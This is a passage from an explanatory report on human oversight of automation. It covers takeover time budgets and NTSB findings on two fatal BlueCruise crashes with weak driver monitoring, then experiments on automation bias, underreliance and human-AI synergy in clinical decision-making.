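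The buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input. It has to cover the manoeuvre and any error in the predicted takeover time, and leave the driver enough time not to feel rushed. When the reviewers subtracted takeover times from the time budgets recommended in earlier experiments, the average buffer was 6.0 seconds. The average takeover time, which ends at the first input, was 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, a system that predicts a takeover time of three seconds should allow about nine, and one that predicts five seconds, as is likely for a driver who is reading in heavy traffic, should allow about 11.

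Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, used a simulator to look for the right buffer. Each of 57 drivers did a memory task while travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. They got a request to take over seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead, and had to change lanes around it. Each driver did this nine times, at three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

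No drivers crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and more worry about an accident. A harder memory task affected fewer of the measures. Drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds braked more gently, felt safer and were more satisfied than those with shorter buffers. Most wanted more than seven seconds in total. The preferred total was close to 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, or about 8.5 seconds for a driver who takes over in 2.72 seconds.

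The experiment supports a longer budget, but it is weak evidence for any particular buffer. Everyone had seven seconds, so the buffer depended on how quickly each driver acted. Drivers who acted within one or two seconds, leaving five or six, may have done better because they were more skilled or alert rather than because they had more time left.

The researchers then turned the drivers' preferences into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Its average error in matching the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. The comparison favored the rule, because the rule was based on the same drivers' preferences and most of them wanted more than seven seconds. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds would have been a fairer comparison. The rule also gives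 some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4. No participant drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown.

#### Warning the driver earlier

To adapt the time budget to the driver, a system must predict how long the driver will need before it issues the takeover request. Well-tested inputs include road and traffic data and sensors that detect hands on the wheel or feet on the pedals. Eye-tracking cameras are promising but can fail in poor light or when something blocks the view, and heart-rate monitors are even less reliable.

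Another option is to split the warning into a first signal that a takeover is likely and a second signal to act. The interval between them should not be too long. In an experiment that the 2025 simulator paper cites, drivers preferred an interval of seven seconds, and they paid more attention to their other task when it was nine seconds.

The driver also has to notice the first signal. Wang and colleagues tested adding a peppermint scent to the usual warning sound. Participants reported smelling it in eight of 13 takeovers when an experimenter released it with the sound, but in only two of eight when it was released three seconds earlier. These numbers are too small to draw conclusions about timing, but they illustrate the risk of counting an early warning as part of the time budget without checking that people perceive it.

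A car cannot warn its driver of a problem before detecting it. At 30 metres per second, giving nine seconds of warning requires the system to recognise the problem 270 metres ahead. That is easy for a motorway exit on a map, but a stationary car at night is much harder to detect, and sometimes the automation misses it entirely.

### Failures with no request

BlueCruise is Ford's hands-free driving system for mapped motorways. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must be ready to take over without being asked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, examined two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which BlueCruise was driving a Mustang Mach-E. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before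 impact.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February. The Ford was doing about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been clearly visible for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for about one second in total and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

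The second crash was in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. One car had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and both other drivers died. The Ford's driver was drunk and was probably looking at a phone. At that speed, the stopped cars could have been visible for about five seconds, although a car that swerved around them just ahead of the Ford may have blocked the view for part of that time. At the speed limit, they could have been visible for nearly eight seconds.

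The drivers got no takeover request because the automation had not identified anything to avoid. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. The equivalent recorder in the San Antonio car saved no data from the crash.

Ford told investigators it would not expect current braking systems that combine radar and camera data to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The company had also designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking can also cause a crash. Ford described its approach to false alarms as consistent with the rest of the industry.

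The concern about false alarms is reasonable, but the 65 mph cut-off leaves the driver as the main protection against a stopped car at the speeds that allow the least time to react. BlueCruise still allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual did not mention the cut-off, so even a careful reader would not have known about it.

The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance, and the San Antonio crash is the clearer case. Police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking, and that driver knew how the system worked. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal standard for impairment, which may be why the Honda was stopped in the lane. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver had traces of cannabis in their system and, the NTSB estimated, a blood alcohol level roughly twice the legal standard. That driver was also going 27 mph over the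 limit and might well have crashed in a car with no automation.

Nobody knows how often crashes like these happen. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the second a month later from the NTSB. US manufacturers must report serious crashes that involve Level 2 systems, but only if they find out about them. Tesla, whose cars automatically send crash data to the company, accounts for about 85% of all reports. That share probably reflects Tesla's data collection more than the relative safety of its cars.

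In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a related investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Despite the system's name, the version in customers' cars requires constant supervision. NHTSA is investigating whether the system, which relies on cameras, can detect when they no longer have a clear view and respond properly, including by alerting the driver.

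### Monitoring the driver

A car that cannot reliably warn its driver about a hazard can at least check that the driver is watching for one. The Fords had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's gaze. The car warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds, and braked if they ignored a series of increasingly urgent warnings.

The system warned both drivers to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash in San Antonio and 26 seconds before the crash in Philadelphia. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer. The San Antonio driver kept glancing up briefly and then back at the screen, so the system classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. The driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

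In Philadelphia, the system recorded five seconds of uninterrupted attention to the road. An image from the camera showed the driver holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone hold a phone there in an identical car, the system consistently recorded that person as looking through the windscreen.

Both weaknesses were avoidable. The safety-rating organisation Euro NCAP sets stricter tests for cars that want its top ratings:

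| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's test |
|---|---|---|
| Warning after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected once they total 10 seconds out of 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the limit for repeated short looks. Another warning might not have changed the driver's behavior, since two earlier ones had little lasting effect. But under the stricter rule, a 0.2-second glance would not have reset the count.

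Experiments support requiring a longer look at the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after looks shorter than 1.1 seconds. There were some collisions after the longer looks and none after the shorter ones. Expectation also matters. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, only 1% of the driving scenes contained a hazard, and people who got a brief view of each scene missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

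The NTSB recommended that Ford change its driver monitoring to add up short distractions, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and time its warnings to keep the driver's eyes on the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with Level 2 systems. It also recommended that:

- Ford keep automatic emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can set the speed above the legal limit;
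- NHTSA require cars to record what their Level 2 systems were doing before a crash, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes;
- the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for the design of such systems, including maximum speeds.

The NTSB has no power to enforce these recommendations. It first asked for better data recording in 2017, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider it. The European Union has moved faster. It has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

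Camera-based monitoring has limits that stricter timers will not remove. A camera can record where a driver is looking, but the driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. Ford's system was also not designed to detect drunkenness, so the NTSB repeated its call for all new cars to have technology that detects alcohol impairment and can limit or prevent driving.

The NTSB therefore also favours designs that give the driver something to do. Some Level 2 systems hold the lane a little less precisely and let the driver share the steering, and research suggests their drivers stay more engaged. This fits what Endsley and Kiris found about keeping people active. The approach doesn't work for hands-free systems, because their selling point is that the driver doesn't have to steer.

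### If nobody takes over

Some drivers will not respond to any request because they have fallen asleep or become ill. The car then needs a manoeuvre that brings it to its fallback state without the driver. BlueCruise has a limited version of this. If the driver keeps looking away through all the warnings, the car slows to about 6 mph, or stops if it cannot detect the lane markings. The manoeuvre did not activate in either crash because the system had recorded both drivers as attentive.

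Drivers of Level 3 cars are allowed to look away from the road, so they need more time and warning than drivers who must keep watching it. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States use to approve automated lane-keeping systems, calls the takeover request a "transition demand". For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, it must come as soon as the system detects the event. The warning must become more intense within four seconds of starting, and the car must keep driving itself in the meantime.

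If the driver still has not responded, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. Except in a severe failure, this can start no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that held its speed for ten seconds and then braked at that rate would stop 17.5 seconds after the demand, having travelled about 410 metres. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

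Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in its lane on a dark motorway becomes the same kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit. A system that can change lanes and reach the hard shoulder has a much better fallback state, but to get there it must detect the traffic around it well enough, and its ability to do that may be what has failed.

Regulation 157 sets requirements for the vehicle, and national law determines what the person must do. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone who sits in the driving seat while an authorised car drives itself. That person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car issues a transition demand, they must take control by the end of a set period, when their immunity ends whether or not they have taken over. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the person to prepare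 and take control, but does not specify a number of seconds. It also requires the car to be able to deal safely with a person who fails to take control. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

Under the British approach, the person's duty to take over begins when the car demands it, so the approach depends on the car detecting its own limits. German law also requires the driver to take over without a request if it is obvious that the system can no longer drive properly. That covers some failures that the car gives no warning of, but a driver who has been legally watching a film may not notice even an obvious failure in time. Neither rule would have changed the position of the two BlueCruise drivers, who were responsible for watching the road throughout.

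## What happens to expert judgement when the AI is wrong?

The BlueCruise drivers got no takeover request because the automation had not identified the stopped cars. Doctors and nurses are in a similar position when an AI gives them a wrong recommendation, because it looks like a right one. In experiments, people often do worse with a wrong recommendation than with no AI, and few notice the problem. Experience offers some protection, though how much varies between studies. People also ignore the AI when it is right, and this can cause more errors than following it when it is wrong.

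### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive-care cases. They describe the experiment, an example of a method they call Joint Activity Testing, in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, with one of four kinds of help:

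- no AI;
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated patients heading for an emergency, who should get high ratings, from the others, who should get low ones. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

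A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is the difference between two average ratings. Suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and safe patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% loss reverses it, so the nurses are slightly more worried about the safe patients than the emergency patients.

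Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect in both directions. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, and participants still followed bad predictions when the highlighted data did not support them. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the solid red bar showing the prediction "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations.

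The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own. Its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge these cases, even though a hospital might expect nurses to correct the AI there. Further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers found no sign that participants were making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

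#### How often must the AI be right?

Whether help like this is worth having depends on how often the prediction is good. Take mid-range values of 60% for the gain and 108% for the loss, and let *p* be the share of cases with a good prediction. The gains and losses cancel out when

**60 × p = 108 × (1 − p)**

This gives *p* = 108/168, or about 64%. If fewer than 64% of cases are of the good kind, the nurses do better on average without the AI. If we use the ends of the reported ranges instead, the break-even point falls between 59% and 69%.

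This calculation includes only the most correct and the most misleading predictions. Many real predictions fall in between and have smaller effects, so 64% is not an accuracy target for a real product. The calculation also counts a missed emergency as no worse than needless worry about a stable patient.

An average can also hide the harm. If 90% of predictions were good, the average gain would be about 43%, but for the other 10% of patients, the nurses' concern would be no better than guessing.

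### Does experience protect people?

Only 12 of Morey's 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the study is mainly about beginners. An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

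| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still graded most of the mammograms incorrectly. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

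Dratsch and colleagues report no results for the same radiologists without suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade, so the table cannot show how much of the drop the suggestions caused. An error rate of 12 in 40 is probably much higher than a hospital would accept in a real product. Sánchez notes that evidence of harm from medical AI generally comes from small or non-randomised studies such as this one.

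In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

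This suggests that experts can resist a false alarm completely, at least on this task. But with so few readers, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change a group's result.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A chatbot can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such arguments in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical training. They randomly assigned the students to get no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one written to be plausible, often by drawing a false conclusion from true premises.

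Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, gives the results for each group of 37 students:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

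Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by almost the same amount. Students who had read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who had read misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could not use their confidence to judge when to ask for help.

The questions were very hard for this group. Students without explanations scored 21%, and guessing among five options would score 20%, so they had little knowledge with which to resist a bad argument. Oddly, correct explanations barely helped, but misleading ones led students to the promoted option in about 64% of all their answers, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. The researchers matched the two sets of explanations for length and format, but the sets may have differed in how directly they pointed to an option. The trial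 is therefore better evidence that misleading explanations can steer beginners than that correct ones are useless to them.

Supervision may also matter. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this artificial test with a study of 372 senior medical students who used AI under experienced clinicians for 12 months. In surveys, students who engaged more with the AI later reported understanding AI better, which was in turn associated with better self-reported critical thinking. But people can misjudge how critically they think.

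The evidence on qualified doctors is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, and those with more clinical experience were more resistant to it.

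NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. The course evidently did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. However, some of the difference may have arisen because good advice helped the second group, rather than because bad advice harmed the first.

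### An AI that gets worse

A recommendation system can also deteriorate after months of working well, for example because a sensor develops a fault or the patient population changes. Hospitals often rely on the doctors who use the system to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians.

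Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. The screen also showed each sound as a graph. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the next three. In the last block, the graph came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

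Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, when the AI was good, they were less accurate than the AI alone. In the last three blocks they were more accurate than the AI, so they resisted some of its bad advice, but they were less accurate than people working without it.

Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the share rose to 37.5%.

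#### Answering before seeing the AI

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording on their own, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers expected the second group to catch more errors.

In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI first. Three people in each group noticed the decline unprompted.

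This group went wrong by switching to the AI's answers. The accuracy of their first answers, given without the AI, did not fall significantly over the four blocks. In the last block the AI was wrong about every recording, so its answer differed from theirs only when they were right, and every switch replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The evidence that answering first does harm is weak. Schlicker and colleagues had 24 people in each group, and the spread of scores they report implies a rough 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the 12.5-point difference in the last block. It is safer to conclude that cognitive forcing did not help here. It did help in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), an experiment with trainee teachers.

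Schlicker and colleagues list several limits of their study. More than a third of the participants were still students. Participants worked in a quiet room on a single task, without the patient's other information, whereas a doctor in practice would have more evidence but also more interruptions and less time. The decline was fast and always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Real faults may be subtler or come and go. Because the mismatched graphs appeared only in the last block, nobody can separate their effect from that of an AI that was always wrong.

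They also propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together could do better than the AI alone, or at least as well as the person alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can monitor results across many patients while a doctor sees one at a time.

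### Why people follow a wrong answer

Researchers have offered several explanations for automation bias, and they imply different remedies.

One explanation for experts' mistakes when the AI is wrong is that they search less. A radiologist who sees a clean AI report may not look as carefully at the corners of the image. In an eye-tracking experiment in colonoscopy, doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, which fits this explanation. If it is right, requiring people to examine the case themselves should help.

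Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. Someone who sees "abnormal" before hearing a heartbeat may listen for a murmur and interpret an ambiguous sound as one. The remedy would be to hide the AI's answer until the person has formed their own.

Neither explanation fits well with the behaviour of Schlicker's participants who answered first. They listened to the recording and committed to an answer before the AI could influence them, yet they still gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves rather than the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the blocks, although those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

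A simple calculation shows why self-doubt might have seemed reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, and that the physician and the AI make their mistakes independently. This assumed figure makes it possible to work out how often they would disagree, and how often the AI would be right when they did:

| AI accuracy | Recordings on which they disagree | AI is right when they disagree |
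|---|---|---|
| 96% (what participants were told) | 22% | 86% |
| 90% (first block) | 26% | 69% |
| 60% (second block) | 44% | 27% |
| 50% (third block) | 50% | 20% |
| 0% (last block) | 80% | 0% |

A physician who believes the AI is 96% accurate should usually defer to it when they disagree. As the AI gets worse, disagreements become more common, but the physician could conclude either that the AI is failing or that the recordings are getting harder and they are struggling themselves. Someone who has just read the accuracy figure will tend to blame themselves. Seeing the correct answers along the way could have settled the question, but the experiment didn't provide them. Doctors often have the same problem, since they may not learn for months, or ever, whether a diagnosis was right.

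If this explanation is correct, making people think first is not enough. They also need up-to-date information about the AI's accuracy, so that they know when to trust their own judgement. Schlicker and colleagues present the explanation as tentative because they did not design the experiment to test it.

Different explanations can also apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. When they changed the grade, their reasons were split fairly evenly between something they had missed that the AI pointed out, greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. AuntMinnie's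 *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were also less confident in their own grades than their more experienced colleagues. That could help explain why they followed the wrong suggestions more often.

### Ignoring the AI when it is right

Experts reject good advice as well as relying too much on AI, so warning people not to trust AI would address only overreliance. In *Do as AI say* (2021), radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading the images, showed no significant difference.

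In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them by about 4%.

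The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, closing about 18% of the gap. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, but fell when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with their own and treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the AI's agreement is not independent confirmation. Giving the AI too little weight would, alone, only reduce its benefit, but treating the opinions as independent can make a radiologist less accurate with the AI than without it.

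Dislike of AI does not seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the participating radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) recorded individual changes of mind among 22 endoscopists. The endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet lining that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each showed cancer or an early stage of it. In 16% of 1,034 decisions, they were wrong although the AI was right.

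Endoscopists were only slightly more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it corrected their mistake than when it contradicted a correct judgement. In 240 decisions, the endoscopist was wrong without the AI and the AI was right. Endoscopists accepted the correction in 86 of these (36%) and kept their wrong answer in the rest, which is underreliance. In another 70 decisions, the endoscopist was right without the AI and the AI was wrong. Endoscopists gave up the correct answer in 20 of these (29%), which is overreliance.

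The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay, and the steadiness of that overlay may have given them a clue. It stayed on the screen without interruption in 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake but in only 38% of those that introduced one. When the researchers asked endoscopists why they had ignored the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

Roser and colleagues found that experts were more likely than others to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was right. They suggest that experts may be averse to algorithms. But the study had only four experts and 11 such switches, five of them by experts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

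Overall, the endoscopists were right in 69% of decisions without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right in 85%. In this experiment, a general warning to distrust the AI could have prevented at most 20 harmful changes of mind and would have put 86 helpful ones at risk. The balance of errors could differ in a clinic, because more than half of the videos showed cancer or an early stage of it, a far higher share than in ordinary practice.

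## When do people and AI decide better together than apart?

The endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus were five percentage points more accurate with AI than without it, but still 11 points less accurate than the AI alone. This is augmentation, because the pair did better than the person alone, but not synergy, which requires the pair to do better than the better partner alone. Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have, on average, had the same result. Synergy is more common when the person is the stronger partner. It also requires the person and the AI to make different mistakes, and the person to be able to tell which of them is wrong.

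The right comparison depends on whether the AI could decide alone. If the law requires a doctor to decide, a hospital mainly needs to know whether doctors decide better with AI than without it. If the AI could decide alone and is more accurate than the doctor and AI together, it is hard to justify involving the doctor on grounds of accuracy, although patients may still want someone who can answer for the decision.

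### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. Many had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

The researchers put these results on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the overall *g* of −0.23 for synergy would mean that the pair scored 2.3 points lower than whichever partner did better alone. Compared with the person alone, the pair had a *g* of +0.64, which would mean it scored 6.4 points higher.

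The result for synergy depended on the task and on who was the stronger partner:

| Effect sizes included | Pair compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

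Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, too few to establish that human-AI pairs gain from working together, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing text or making an image combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

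One research team used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, so its results illustrate the effect of relative skill. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

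Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, so none of these averages is a good prediction for a particular system. The tasks also may not be typical of how people use AI at work, since researchers chose which ones to study and about 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions between set options.

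Most of the experiments used non-generative AI, and none is more recent than June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating meta-analysis by the same team, finds the same pattern in newer work. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 across 171. The confidence interval for the second figure (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the earlier one, so this is not good evidence that pairs have become worse. Fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most research still cannot show whether the person added anything.

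People and AI sometimes do better together than apart. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve, so they were not simply copying its answers. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024 but is now far behind the best, so it is unclear whether people would add as much to a current model.

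### What happens when the partners disagree

Simple arithmetic shows where synergy has to come from. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They disagree on the remaining 32%. If the person backs the right side in a share *q* of these disagreements, the pair's accuracy is

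**0.64 + 0.32*q***

Their combined accuracy is above 80% only if *q*, the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the right answer, is more than one half. A person who always keeps their own answer, always defers to the AI or tosses a coin will be right in half of the disagreements. A second opinion therefore doesn't improve accuracy unless the person can tell who is more likely to be right in a given case, for example from how sure each of them is. Someone who chose correctly in every disagreement would reach 96%.

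If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person is still right 80% of the time, as in the heart-sound example, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. To beat the AI, the person must choose the correct answer in more than 69% of those cases. If they always kept their own answer, they would be right in only 31%.

If the person is the one who is right 90% of the time, these figures swap. The person's own answer is then right in 69% of disagreements, and any well-chosen change of mind makes the pair more accurate than the better partner alone. People tend to stick to their own judgement, as the endoscopists did when they rejected 64% of the AI's correct corrections. This habit does little harm when the person is the stronger partner but a lot when the AI is, which may explain much of the effect of relative skill in the meta-analysis.

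Mistakes are often not independent, since a blurred scan is hard for both a doctor and an AI to read. The more mistakes they share, the fewer useful disagreements they have. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time:

| Both wrong | Both right | Disagree | Accuracy if *q* is 70% | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 64% | 32% | 86.4% | 96% |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 84.0% | 90% |
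| 16% | 76% | 8% | 81.6% | 84% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 80% | 0% | 80.0% | 80% |

In the last row, even a perfect judge of disagreements gains nothing, because there are none.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can even do harm if the person treats it as new.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who do not. Out of 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so someone the doctor flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI uses different evidence, both flag 49 people who are ill and about ten who are healthy, so someone flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill.

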